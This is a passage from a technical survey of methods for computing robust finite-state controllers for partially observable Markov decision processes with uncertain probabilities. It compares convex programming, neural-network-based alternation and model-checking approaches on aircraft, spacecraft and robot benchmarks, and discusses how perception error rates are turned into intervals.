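In a second version, the goal is to save fuel, and a close encounter counts as much as 10,000 newton-seconds of thrust. The intervals are only [0.90, 0.95]. At 200 time steps, the expected cost was 178 newton-seconds without memory and 153 with five memory nodes. The robust evaluation had numerical problems on both models with 600 time steps, and Cubuktepe and colleagues report no costs for them. This is more serious than a failed linear program, because the guarantee depends on the evaluation.

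### Avoiding another aircraft

In the second study, an aircraft must reach its target while staying at least 400 feet from an intruder whose position is known only to within 300 feet. The model divides the relative position into 900 cells and the relative speed into 100, and has 476,009 states and 866,889 transitions. Each second, the pilot responds to advice with a probability in [0.70, 0.90].

Three versions of the model differ in how predictable the intruder is. The table gives the interval for the probability that the intruder accelerates in a particular direction, and lists the success probabilities in the order the paper prints them.

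| Intruder | Interval | Success probability as printed |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | [0.2, 0.8] | 0.997 |
| A2 | [0.3, 0.7] | 0.976 |
| A3 | [0.4, 0.6] | 0.76 |

The best achievable values can't be in this order. A3's interval lies inside A1's, so a controller that guarantees 0.997 against A1 guarantees at least 0.997 against A3. The search might have missed that controller and stopped at 0.76, but much more likely the numbers are reversed and 0.76 belongs to A1.

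The thesis supports this reading. On a smaller aircraft model with 9,100 states, Suilen computed a policy for the interval [0.2, 0.8] and obtained a robust value of 0.73. The same policy achieved 0.95 when the interval was [0.45, 0.55] and the pilot's response was also less uncertain.

The correction reduces the apparent benefit of robustness. Cubuktepe and colleagues tested the policy for A3 against A1, where it succeeded with probability 0.55. According to the printed numbers, planning for the right interval would have raised this probability to 0.997. With the numbers reversed, planning for the right interval raises it to 0.76, which is still a large improvement.

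### Comparison with the 2020 method

Cubuktepe and colleagues ran the quadratic method of Suilen and colleagues on the same problems, using a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. The quadratic method ran out of memory on all three aircraft models and on every spacecraft model except the smallest, where it did slightly better than the new method.

Two coarser aircraft models, with 18,718 states each, allow a comparison with the quadratic method. Sequential convex programming was faster on both and found the better policy on one, while the quadratic method found a slightly better policy on the other. The paper concludes that the methods are comparable on small models and that only sequential convex programming scales to large ones.

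Sequential convex programming had a clearer advantage in Suilen's later comparison, where it found better policies in less time than the quadratic method in every environment. The comparison covered the aircraft and spacecraft problems and Intercept, the benchmark in which an agent has to catch another robot before it leaves. Each run was limited to 30 minutes and 100 rounds on a laptop-class processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. The quadratic method often ran out of time or memory before finishing its first round.

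Neither comparison says much about how close the controllers are to the best possible ones, because both methods search locally.

### Controllers that the search missed

The thesis contains direct evidence that the search misses good controllers. Suilen used sequential convex programming to compute two memoryless policies for each problem, a nominal policy for exact probabilities and a robust policy for wide intervals. The table shows how each performed in both settings. Higher success probabilities and lower costs are better.

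| Problem | Exact probabilities, nominal policy | Exact probabilities, robust policy | Wide intervals, nominal policy | Wide intervals, robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, success | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Spacecraft, success | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.952 | 0.955 |
| Spacecraft, cost | 149.57 | 161.40 | 384.20 | 344.12 |
| Intercept, cost | 18.50 | 22.99 | 30.52 | 36.93 |

If both searches had found the best memoryless policy, the nominal policy would do at least as well as the robust one under exact probabilities, and the robust policy would do at least as well under wide intervals. But on Intercept with wide intervals, the nominal policy has a worst-case cost of 30.52, compared with 36.93 for the robust policy. On the aircraft problem, the robust policy beats the nominal one even when the probabilities are exact. In both cases a better policy was available, but the search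 either got stuck or ran out of rounds.

Suilen concludes that computing a robust policy is generally better when the probabilities are uncertain. The robust policy does better in three of the four rows, but in one of those its advantage is only 0.003. The intervals in that row were [0.70, 0.98] around an exact value of 0.92, much narrower than the [0.50, 0.95] intervals that produced the gap of 60 percentage points.

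An easy precaution is to start the robust search from the nominal policy. Because the algorithm accepts only improvements, the search can keep that policy if it finds nothing better. For Intercept, this would have guaranteed a cost of at most 30.52.

### Choosing the memory in advance

The designer has to choose the number of memory nodes before the search begins. If the search fails with three nodes, the designer can't tell whether the controller needs a fourth or the search needs another starting point.

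Larger controllers require more computation. Increasing the controller from one node to five made the spacecraft model almost ten times as large. In Suilen's tests with up to three nodes, computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, and three nodes did significantly better than one on the spacecraft problems. In later tests by Galesloot and colleagues, however, more memory made this method's results worse.

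The starting policy may be part of the difficulty. If it gives every action and every next node the same probability, all memory nodes behave alike and have the same values, so the controller's choice of next node makes no difference in the first linear program. The search can then begin to use memory only through small asymmetries, such as the special role of the starting node, or through an arbitrary choice by the solver.

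Two restrictions also affect which controllers the search can find. First, every action and every move between nodes must keep a positive probability, so the search can approximate a strict counting rule like the obstacle robot's but cannot find it exactly. Suilen considers deleting very unlikely moves but doubts this is worthwhile, since it would have to happen in every round. Second, the method evaluates controllers with memory pessimistically, and the results feed into the next linear program. This can steer the search away from a controller that is better than its evaluation suggests.

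### The price of robustness

A robust policy can perform worse than the nominal one when the worst case does not occur. On the spacecraft fuel problem, its cost is about 8 per cent higher if the exact probabilities are right, but its worst-case cost with the wide intervals is about 10 per cent lower. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the designer trusts the exact probabilities.

Robust policies also take longer to compute. In the 2021 spacecraft study, computing them took roughly ten times as long as computing policies for exact probabilities. Suilen and colleagues measured this effect for the quadratic method in 2020, on a different aircraft model with 175,861 states. The exact probability of a correct observation was 0.95, which was also the upper bound of the intervals. The table shows the solver's running time for four required success probabilities.

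| Required success probability | Exactly 0.95 | [0.90, 0.95] | [0.75, 0.95] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 s | 40 s | 107 s |
| 0.93 | 137 s | 637 s | 1,314 s |
| 0.95 | 274 s | 1,476 s | No solution in an hour |
| 0.97 | 340 s | No solution in an hour | No solution in an hour |

The wider interval takes longer mainly because the search needs more rounds. For a success probability of 0.93, the search needed 22 rounds with the exact probability, 67 with the narrow interval and 143 with the wide one. The increase was even larger in a small maze with 30 states, where the search needed 49, 104 and 2,122 rounds, respectively, under the strictest limit on expected cost.

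Wider intervals do not always have this effect. In a problem about scheduling network traffic, adding uncertainty left the number of rounds unchanged but slightly more than doubled the running time, because each round was harder to solve. The increase was steepest where the threshold was close to the limit of what the method could achieve, so a designer who accepts a slightly lower guarantee may need far less computing time.

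## Does alternating between worst-case models and better controllers work?

A designer can repeatedly find the admissible model on which the current controller does worst and improve the controller on that model, which avoids optimising over all admissible models at once. Each selected model has exact probabilities, so the improvement step needs only a method for ordinary POMDPs. This approach has produced some of the best controllers so far for problems with thousands of states, but it can cycle or stop at a poor controller.

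### When the alternation settles and when it cycles

For the obstacle robot, the alternation settles almost immediately because the worst model for any counting rule is q = 0.7. The designer picks the best rule of the allowed size for q = 0.7, and the worst model does not change.

Settling in this way proves that the controller is optimal. Suppose that σ* is the best controller for model P*, and that P* is the worst model for σ*. Then every other controller σ satisfies

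inf_P V(σ, P) ≤ V(σ, P*) ≤ V(σ*, P*) = inf_P V(σ*, P)

so its robust value is no higher than that of σ*. The argument requires σ* to be the best controller for P*. If the designer's method finds only local improvements, the alternation can settle at a local optimum.

Such a pair may not exist. In the earlier example, the robot has time for one look, and its sensor is either normal (right with probability 0.9) or reversed (right with probability 0.2). The best controller for the normal sensor follows the reading, which succeeds with probability only 0.2 if the sensor is reversed. The best controller for the reversed sensor does the opposite, which succeeds with probability only 0.1 if the sensor is normal. The normal sensor is then the worst case again, so the alternation never ends. It never produces the controller that ignores the reading and always passes on the right, although that controller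 succeeds with probability 0.5 with either sensor.

More looks do not help. With 100 looks, the best controller for the normal sensor follows the majority of the readings and the best one for the reversed sensor follows the minority, so each almost always fails with the other sensor. A controller that first identifies which sensor it has can guarantee about 0.92, but a designer who plans for one sensor at a time has no reason to build it.

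### Pessimistic iterative planning

Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs*, apply the alternation to interval uncertainty. Their algorithm, rFSCNet, uses a recurrent neural network to decide what the controller should remember. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute a policy for the current model, which has exact probabilities.
2. Simulate this policy and train the network to imitate it.
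3. Extract a finite-state controller from the network.
4. Compute the controller's robust value over the whole uncertainty set.
5. Use the results to choose a model that is bad for this controller, and start the next round with it.

The algorithm stops when the robust value meets a threshold or after a fixed number of rounds. It returns the best controller it has found, so a cycle wastes time but doesn't make the result worse.

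The policy in step 1 is called the supervision policy. Finding the best policy for even one POMDP is undecidable, so Galesloot and colleagues use fast approximations. The simplest, QMDP, scores each action by

Q(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) · Q*(s, a)

Here Q*(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally with the state visible. The policy picks the action with the lowest score. QMDP plans as if the agent will see the state after one step, so it undervalues information. In the Heaven and Hell problem, for example, it assigns no benefit to the detour to the sign. A second approximation, the fast informed bound, also takes the next observation into account, but using it made no major difference to the results.

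In step 2, the algorithm simulates 256 runs of up to 200 steps and records the supervision policy's choice at every step. The supervision policy acts on a belief, which it can compute because the current model has exact probabilities. The network learns to reproduce these choices from the observations alone. Its memory is a list of 16 numbers, called the hidden state, which it updates after each observation. Each round continues training the same network but uses only data from the latest model, an approach the researchers found most stable. Earlier worst cases therefore influence the controller only through what the network has retained from previous rounds.

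### From network to controller

The network's hidden state can take infinitely many values, so computing the network's robust value is intractable. The algorithm therefore groups the hidden states that occur in the simulations into a few clusters, at most nine in the main experiments. Each cluster becomes one of the controller's memory nodes. For every node and observation, the algorithm feeds the cluster's representative hidden state and the observation into the network. The network's output gives the controller's action probabilities, and the cluster that contains the new hidden state becomes the next node.

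Clustering can discard information the controller needs. Suppose a network has learned to count the obstacle robot's readings up to a lead of 3, which takes five memory nodes and guarantees a success probability of 0.927. With only three clusters, leads of 1 and 2 must share a node. If the extracted controller then passes after one more matching reading and returns to "level" after an opposite one, it follows the rule with k = 2 and guarantees only 0.845.

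The guarantee from step 4 covers only the extracted controller, so a designer who instead deploys the network because it does better in simulation has no guarantee. Poor extraction also harms the search, because the algorithm then picks the next model to exploit faults in the extracted controller that the network may not have.

### Choosing the next model

The robust evaluation in step 4 lets nature choose different probabilities at different memory nodes. An ordinary POMDP has only one distribution for each state and action, so the worst case from the evaluation cannot serve directly as the next model. Galesloot and colleagues solve a linear program that picks a single distribution T(· | s, a) for each state and action. Within the given intervals, it maximises

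Σ_(n,s′,n′) T(s′ | s, a) · ψ(a, n′ | s, n) · V(s′, n′)

where V is the worst-case cost from step 4 and ψ is the probability that the controller, in state s and node n, takes action a and moves to node n′.

This is a heuristic because the sum gives every memory node the same weight, however often the controller reaches it. For example, suppose the rover that measures the size and texture of sand stores the size reading only in its memory, and the sand is again large and angular. A texture error causes a failure if the rover remembers "large" and prevents one if it remembers "small". These effects cancel in the sum, so every texture error rate e₂ between 0.1 and 0.3 is an equally good solution. But the rover measures the size correctly at least 70 per cent of the time, so a high e₂ causes more failures than it prevents. The linear program could therefore return e₂ = 0.1, together with e₁ =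 0.3 for the size measurement. The rover succeeds with probability 0.66 in that model, compared with 0.58 in the true worst case.

A poor choice here can slow or misdirect the search, but it cannot invalidate the guarantee, which comes from the separate evaluation in step 4.

In the 2024 version, Galesloot and colleagues stated that the alternation converges to a local optimum if each new controller improves on the last and each new model is truly the worst case. If "improves" means doing better on the selected model, the two-sensor example meets both conditions and still cycles. In the final version, they dropped the claim and called convergence an open problem. They noted that standard results on equilibria do not apply directly, because each side responds only to the other's last move and does not anticipate the reply.

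### Results against convex programming

The experiments compare rFSCNet with sequential convex programming on four problems. In the aircraft problem, the pilot's responsiveness and the intruder's changes of direction both have probabilities in [0.6, 0.8]. The other three are grid worlds with moving adversaries, where each move has a probability in [0.1, 0.4] of taking the agent several steps instead of one. The table gives worst-case expected costs, so lower is better. The rFSCNet results come from 20 runs with different random seeds.

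| | Aircraft | Avoid | Evade | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound (state visible) | 94.24 | 18.05 | 31.19 | 16.99 |
| Convex programming, 3 nodes | 116.03 | 20.07 | 37.97 | 31.57 |
| Convex programming, 9 nodes | 116.58 | 29.51 | 39.78 | 101.12 |
| rFSCNet, up to 9 nodes, median | 103.91 | 18.29 | 37.95 | 47.82 |
| rFSCNet, up to 9 nodes, best run | 102.10 | 18.20 | 37.10 | 31.61 |

On Avoid, the median controller is within 1.4 per cent of the lower bound, so almost no improvement is possible. On the aircraft problem, rFSCNet more than halves the gap between convex programming and the bound. The two methods are about equal on Evade.

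Convex programming with three nodes clearly wins on Intercept, where even the best of the 20 rFSCNet runs only matches it. Intercept requires the agent to gather information, which QMDP handles badly, and the network can learn only what the supervision policy demonstrates. Results on Intercept also varied widely between runs, with an interquartile range of about 27. (The 2024 version gave slightly different medians for the aircraft, 103.30, and for Evade, 37.61.)

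More memory made convex programming worse. A nine-node controller can imitate a three-node one as closely as desired, so the best nine-node cost on Intercept is at most about 31.57, yet the search returned 101.12. Galesloot and colleagues suggest that the extra variables create more local optima in which the search can get stuck. They also varied the memory limit on two of the problems:

| Memory nodes | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 16 |
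|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, convex programming | 116.03 | 116.52 | 115.88 | 116.58 | 157.20 |
| Aircraft, rFSCNet | 103.75 | 103.38 | 103.36 | 102.95 | 103.28 |
| Evade, convex programming | 37.98 | 37.99 | 39.76 | 39.78 | 147.39 |
| Evade, rFSCNet | 38.69 | 38.18 | 38.35 | 37.96 | 38.48 |

The paper gives two medians for rFSCNet on the aircraft problem with nine nodes, 103.91 and 102.95, without explaining the difference. Both are far below the cost for convex programming.

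A designer who uses rFSCNet can therefore set a generous memory limit without much risk. The comparison is somewhat unfair to convex programming, though, because convex programming had only one starting policy per setting. Restarting it from other policies, as Cubuktepe and colleagues recommend, might have improved its results.

### Does the worst-case model matter?

The gains over convex programming could come from the network alone. To test this, Galesloot and colleagues ran the same algorithm without choosing worst-case models. Two variants used a fixed model built from the lower or upper ends of the intervals, a third used a fixed random model, and a fourth drew a new random model each round.

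On the aircraft problem and Intercept, choosing worst-case models gave a median cost below the best quarter of each variant's runs. On Evade, ignoring the uncertainty did about as well. On Avoid, the fixed model built from the upper ends did slightly better than the full algorithm, probably because it happened to be close to the worst case, while the other variants did very poorly. This fits what Krale and colleagues found, that some benchmarks need only a small part of nature's options. A designer could save effort on such problems by guessing the worst case, but a wrong guess can lead to very poor results, as it did on Avoid.

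### Searching a hundred thousand models

A hidden-model POMDP is a finite set of POMDPs, one of which is the true model. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* addresses essentially the same problem with belief-based methods, which struggled with five models. The RFPG algorithm from *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* handles more than a hundred thousand.

Nature picks one model for the whole run, so the uncertainty is static. In each model, the controller produces an ordinary Markov chain with an exact value, so memory nodes do not make the guarantee pessimistic, as they do with intervals.

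The paper's introductory example is a small grid with an obstacle in one of three places, each of which gives a different model. The agent can detect only whether there is an obstacle in its current row, and wind sometimes pushes it south. A controller designed for any one model alone hits the obstacle at least once on average in some other model. RFPG finds a controller with two memory nodes that locates the obstacle and has at most about a 2 per cent chance of hitting it in any of the three models.

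Finding the worst model is harder when there are many. RFPG uses the fact that a given action in a given state has the same effect in most models. Suppose there are five obstacles, each with its own set of ten possible cells. This gives 10⁵ = 100,000 models, but entering any of these cells has only two possible outcomes, depending on whether an obstacle is there. RFPG merges identical outcomes into one compact model and passes it to PAYNT, a synthesis tool built on the model checker Storm.

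PAYNT first solves an easier problem in which each state can follow a different model, as if all fifty cells could contain obstacles at once. This gives a lower bound on the controller's value in every model. If the worst case in this easier problem matches a single model, that model is the worst one. Otherwise, PAYNT splits the set of models, for example by fixing the position of one obstacle, and repeats the calculation on each part. It can discard any part whose lower bound is above the value of a model it has already found.

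### Small steps instead of best replies

RFPG then improves the controller slightly on the worst model instead of optimising it fully. The controller's action and memory probabilities depend on adjustable parameters θ, and each step changes them by

θ ← θ + α · ∇V_worst(θ)

where α is the step size and ∇V_worst is the gradient of the controller's value in the worst model. Solving a system of linear equations gives the exact gradient, without simulation. RFPG takes ten such steps before it searches for the worst model again.

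This is called a subgradient step because the robust value has no gradient where two models tie for worst. A step that helps in one model can make another model the new worst case, so the robust value can fall. In the two-sensor problem with one look, let p be the probability that the robot trusts the reading. Its success probability is 0.1 + 0.8p with the normal sensor and 0.8 − 0.6p with the reversed one. For simplicity, suppose that the algorithm adjusts p directly with α = 0.1 and checks for the worst model after every step:

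| Step | p | Worst sensor | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.48 | Normal | 0.484 |
| 1 | 0.56 | Reversed | 0.464 |
| 2 | 0.50 | Tie | 0.500 |

The first step makes the controller worse, and the second reaches the optimum. The next step will move away from the optimum, because both gradients point away from the tie. RFPG therefore keeps the best controller it has found.

Shrinking the steps over time would make p converge to 0.5, because the robust value in this small problem has a single peak. With hidden states and several memory nodes, the robust value can have many peaks. Even on a single POMDP, gradient ascent is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum.

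RFPG can set the memory size automatically. It briefly runs SAYNT, an existing POMDP solver, on a sample of the models and, for each observation, uses the largest memory that any of them needed.

### Performance on models left out of training

The experiments compare RFPG with SAYNT and with ordinary gradient ascent. Neither baseline can handle the full sets of models, so each worked on ten randomly chosen models, in one of two ways. "Enumeration" computes a controller for each model separately and keeps the one with the best worst case over the ten. "Union" computes one controller for the average over all ten. PAYNT then found each controller's worst value over the full set.

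The table shows these values relative to RFPG trained on the full set, which scores 1.00 in every row. The baseline column gives the best of the four baselines for each problem.

| Problem | Models | States | Best baseline, ten models | RFPG, same ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 10×10 grid | 81 | 299 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network scheduling | 140 | 4,000 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 13,000 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
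| Rover scheduling | 6,000 | 86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles, 8×8 grid | 12,000 | 380 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Power management | 131,000 | 737 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

On five of the six problems, RFPG did better on the full set than every baseline given the same ten training models. The advantage was largest in power management, where a device must serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. There, training on ten models achieved 91 per cent of the value from training on the full set.

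Searching the full set helped on the three problems with the most models but not on network scheduling or Avoid. The score of 1.23 on Avoid has a standard error of 0.39, so it doesn't show that using fewer models is better.

One run on the 8×8 grid shows why averages and single models are poor substitutes for the worst case. A controller that gradient ascent had tuned to one of ten obstacle layouts scored −22.5 on that layout and −240.3 on another. RFPG's controller, trained on all ten, scored between −93.5 and −148.8. It gave up performance on the easy layouts to do better on the hard ones.

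Replacing the worst model with a random one in each round made little difference on network scheduling, which has 140 models. On power management, which has 131,000 models, it produced much worse controllers whose values fluctuated strongly during training.

### Reinforcement learning for larger state spaces

RFPG's exact gradients take a lot of computation when there are many states. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) avoids them with a method called Lexpop. Lexpop trains a recurrent network by trial and error in a fast simulator, extracts a finite-state controller from it, and uses PAYNT to find the model on which that controller performs worst. Unlike rFSCNet, Lexpop needs no supervision policy, so it isn't limited by QMDP's failure to account for the value of gathering information.

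Lexpop also keeps every worst-case model it has found and trains on all of them. This addresses the problem when there are 100 looks and two sensors, because a network that trains on both sensors benefits from learning which one it has. But the problem remains with one look, because equal weight on both sensors still favours trusting the reading, which guarantees only 0.2.

Hudák and colleagues gave each method an hour and repeated every run ten times. The table shows the average robust value over the middle half of the runs, and higher values are better. Lexpop has two extraction methods, and its column shows results for the one that did better overall.

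| Problem | Models | States | RFPG | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover scheduling | 6,000 | 86 | 299.24 | 294.68 |
| Obstacles, 8×8 grid | 12,000 | 380 | −205.05 | −218.29 |
| Network scheduling | 140 | 4,000 | 3.51 | 3.78 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 13,000 | −174.23 | −163.15 |
| Drone | 3,200 | 44,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Avoid, large | 7,056 | 45,000 | −228.42 | −170.53 |
| Moving obstacles | 400 | 262,000 | −2,113.79 | −86.86 |

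RFPG does better on the two smallest problems and Lexpop on the larger ones. The gaps are widest on the drone and moving-obstacle problems, partly because the researchers limited RFPG to one memory node there. With more memory, it could not finish a single round.

SIG, the extraction method in the table, trains a second network to imitate the first. The second network's memory can hold only one of a chosen number of nodes, so it translates directly into a controller. The alternative, Alergia, arranges sampled histories in a tree and merges branches whose later behaviour is statistically indistinguishable. It does not let the designer set the controller's size, and its larger controllers took up to six times as long to verify.

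On ordinary POMDPs, extracting a controller from the network reduces performance only slightly. In a drone problem with 520,000 states, the network reached the target with probability 0.61 in simulation, and the three-node controllers extracted from it had a verified probability of about 0.58, compared with 0.40 for SAYNT.

Sets of models are harder because the memory has to track both the hidden state and clues about which model is true. On the large version of Avoid, the gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved, so a better network does not always lead to a better guarantee. When Hudák and colleagues stopped restricting the second network to a few memory nodes, it matched the first, which showed that the restriction had caused the gap.

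### Ruling out controllers for good

A search can avoid cycles by never returning to a controller that has failed. In the method of Heck and colleagues, the logic solver Z3 proposes controllers and the model checker Storm evaluates them:

1. Z3 fixes some of the controller's choices, such as what to do after two of the possible observations.
2. Storm computes the best value that any completion could reach, even if the remaining choices could depend on the hidden state. If this value is below the threshold, Z3 rules out every completion at once.
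3. Before doing so, the method drops any fixed choice that had no effect on the result, such as one for a situation that the agent never reaches. This rules out more controllers.
4. Once Z3 has a complete controller, it looks for a model in which the controller fails. If there is one, Z3 records the failure as a new constraint and continues. If there is none, the controller is a solution.

There are finitely many controllers of a given size, and each failure rules out at least one, so the search must eventually find a controller that works or prove that none of that size exists. Neither rFSCNet nor RFPG can do this. In practice, the search may run out of time first.

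The method considers only deterministic controllers. It can therefore miss solutions that need random choices, as in the two-action example of Brice and colleagues.

Heck and colleagues tested the method on 372 benchmarks, but only 194 of these ask for robustness across several models. They fall into two groups:

| Task | Benchmarks | Solved in 30 minutes | Solved by no other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
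| Find a small decision tree that works in every model | 112 | 77 | 53 |
| Find a solution of fixed size that works in every model | 82 | 43 | 16 |

Both groups mix problems with hidden and visible states, so the totals do not measure performance on uncertain POMDPs alone. The first group has 14 problems, each with eight limits on tree size. Two small obstacle problems in it have labels that indicate two and three memory nodes. The method settled all eight sizes for both. One needs a tree with 15 nodes, and the other has no suitable tree with 15 nodes or fewer. In the second group, an extended version of PAYNT also solved 43 benchmarks, including 16 that the new method did not.

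The method cannot handle intervals directly because they contain infinitely many models, but a designer can apply it to a finite selection of those models. If no controller of a given size works for the selection, none works for the full intervals, since they include the selected models. A controller that works for the selection may still fail for other models in the intervals, so the designer has to evaluate it over the full intervals.

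## What do the guarantees mean for an agent with learned perception?

A robot that finds obstacles with a camera and a neural network acts on the network's output. Nobody can calculate the network's error rates from its design, so engineers estimate them from labelled test images and enter them in the model as intervals of observation probabilities. The guarantee holds only if the true rates lie within those intervals and the errors follow the pattern the model assumes.

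### From test images to intervals

Engineers start with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gives each answer for each true state. Dividing each count by its row total gives an estimate of the observation function:

O(s, z) ≈ (test images from state s that the network labels z) / (test images from state s)

For n independent readings, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate within ε of the estimate with confidence 1 − α, where

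ε = √( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

Of the obstacle robot's 185 test readings, 148 were correct, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of [0.7, 0.9] and a guarantee of 0.845 for k = 2. With 18,500 readings and the same proportion correct, the interval shrinks to [0.79, 0.81] and the guarantee rises to 0.934. A designer who needs a guarantee of 0.9 can therefore collect more data instead of adding memory nodes. About 740 readings are enough, because the controller with k = 2 guarantees 0.9 when q ≥ 0.75.

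The guarantee contains two separate probabilities. If engineers repeated the test many times, at least 95 per cent of the resulting intervals would contain the true q. The 0.845 applies to the robot's runs, provided that this interval contains the true q.

Hoeffding's inequality is simple but gives a wider interval than necessary. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is about [0.735, 0.855] for the same 185 readings and raises the guarantee to 0.885. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this interval because its true confidence is never below the stated level.

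A detector whose accuracy varies with the state needs several intervals, all of which must be correct simultaneously. Cleaveland and colleagues divide the states into bins and split the permitted error probability α equally among them. With ten bins and an overall confidence of 95 per cent, each interval needs a confidence of 99.5 per cent. By Hoeffding's inequality, 300 readings per bin, or 3,000 in total, are then enough for a margin of ±0.1.

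Errors that never occur in the test can still occur in operation. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. In 2,101 test images the plane pointed to the left, and the network read none of them as pointing to the right. The estimated probability of this error is zero, but the Clopper-Pearson interval extends to about 0.0018. An error with that probability would occur at least once in about 5 per cent of runs with 30 such images. The interval also starts at zero, so methods that require graph-preserving uncertainty cannot use it unless the designer sets a small positive lower bound.

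Intervals can also make the analysis much slower. With exact probabilities, the model checker PRISM analysed 30 steps of the taxiing system in under 0.1 seconds. When Păsăreanu and colleagues used another tool to calculate confidence intervals for the whole system, they could not get beyond four steps in two hours, even though they left out transitions that never occurred in the data. That tool treats each unknown probability as constant throughout the run, which is harder to compute.

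### Choosing a controller from measured error rates

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) uses the confusion matrix to find a controller, rather than only to check a given one. Its method, DeepDECS, starts from a model with perfect perception and adds the network's errors. It then searches for controllers that satisfy the requirements and offer good trade-offs between competing goals.

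In their first case study, a simulated robot travels between waypoints and may meet another moving agent. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to wait or proceed. The robot must have at least a 0.9 probability of completing its journey without a collision. Beyond that requirement, the designer trades safety against travel time.

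The controller also receives the result of a run-time check, which an input passes if the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8. The check separates reliable predictions from unreliable ones, as the results on 49,000 test samples show:

| Check | Share of samples | Collision courses recognised | Safe courses recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 59% | 93% | 95% |
| Failed | 41% | 89% | 50% |

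Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse, because a controller can ignore its result. In their experiments, one check brought the controllers much closer to the performance possible with perfect perception, and a second check helped only a little more.

The second case study concerns a self-driving car that may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the controller chooses among visual, acoustic and haptic alerts. For comparison, the researchers also synthesised controllers as if the network were always right. The actual outcomes differed considerably from the predicted ones, and none of these controllers satisfied the limits on risk and driver nuisance.

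These models are simpler than uncertain POMDPs in two ways. First, the controllers react only to the latest prediction and check result, and to what the system can observe directly. Unlike the obstacle robot, they have no memory for accumulating evidence. Second, the error rates are exact numbers, not intervals. Calinescu and colleagues considered a POMDP but chose a parametric Markov chain because the available POMDP tools could not handle their combinations of requirements. POMDP support is still limited in the model checker Storm. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), its programming interface has no regular model-checking method for POMDPs because the general problem is undecidable.

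The missing intervals would make little difference to the robot. In its model, the other agent is nearby with probability 0.8 and is then on a collision course with probability 0.25. Without the run-time check, the network recognises 90.5 per cent of collision courses and 77.6 per cent of safe ones. If the robot waits exactly when the network predicts a collision, each attempt ends in one of three ways:

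- It collides with probability 0.2 × 0.095, or about 0.019.
- It gets through with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.776, or about 0.666.
- Otherwise, it waits and tries again.

The robot therefore completes this part of its journey safely with probability 0.972. Hoeffding intervals with a joint confidence of 95 per cent lower the two recognition rates by 0.020 and 0.007, which reduces the guarantee only to 0.967.

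With this much data, sampling error is a minor concern. A much bigger one is that the test data may not resemble what the robot meets in operation. Calinescu and colleagues say their guarantees depend on this resemblance, and give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer and then used in snow.

### When a detector repeats its mistakes

The obstacle robot's guarantee assumes that errors in its readings are independent. A camera that takes two pictures from the same spot in the same light may well make the same error twice. In the extreme case, every later reading repeats the first. The robot then reaches any required lead k on the side of its first reading, so it succeeds with probability q whatever k is. Its worst-case success probability is therefore 0.7 rather than the certified 0.845, and extra memory doesn't raise it.

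A test on separate images cannot reveal this problem, because the detector is right equally often whether or not it repeats its readings. Dynamic uncertainty does not cover it either. Nature may change q before every look, but only within [0.7, 0.9], whereas here the probability of a correct reading after a wrong one is zero.

Partial repetition also does considerable damage. In the next table, q = 0.7, and each reading after the first repeats the previous one with probability 1/2 and is otherwise a fresh draw.

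| Lead k | Memory nodes | Success, independent readings | Success, half repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.845 | 0.736 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.927 | 0.778 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.986 | 0.852 |
| 7 | 13 | 0.997 | 0.906 |

The remedy is to measure error rates separately after correct and wrong readings. In the table's last column, a reading is correct with probability 0.85 after a correct reading but only 0.35 after a wrong one. The robot's model can already represent this difference because its states pair the obstacle's side with the latest reading. A single interval covering both probabilities would be valid but almost useless, because its lower end of 0.35 would reduce the guarantee for k = 2 to 0.225.

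Measuring these rates requires sequences of images instead of isolated ones, and engineers cannot assume that images in the same sequence are independent. If the 185 readings came from 37 independent scenes with five images each, applying Hoeffding's inequality to the 37 scene averages would give an interval of [0.58, 1] instead of [0.7, 0.9].

If the detector makes the same mistake for the whole run, the model needs a hidden state for scenes the detector gets wrong. Looking again from the same place then doesn't help, so the robot needs another viewpoint or a different sensor.

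The assumption of independent samples from a fixed distribution also affects the analysis of safeguards. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a run-time check that rejects 17.9 per cent of TaxiNet's images. The system takes a new image after each rejection and aborts after ten in a row. If rejections are independent, ten in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million, but a dirty lens could cause the check to reject every image. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe relaxing their assumption as an important task for future research.

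### Putting the network itself into the model

*Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as an exact function from the environment's state to a label, instead of using error rates. A vehicle that stays in the same place therefore always gets the same label, so the model represents repeated mistakes correctly.

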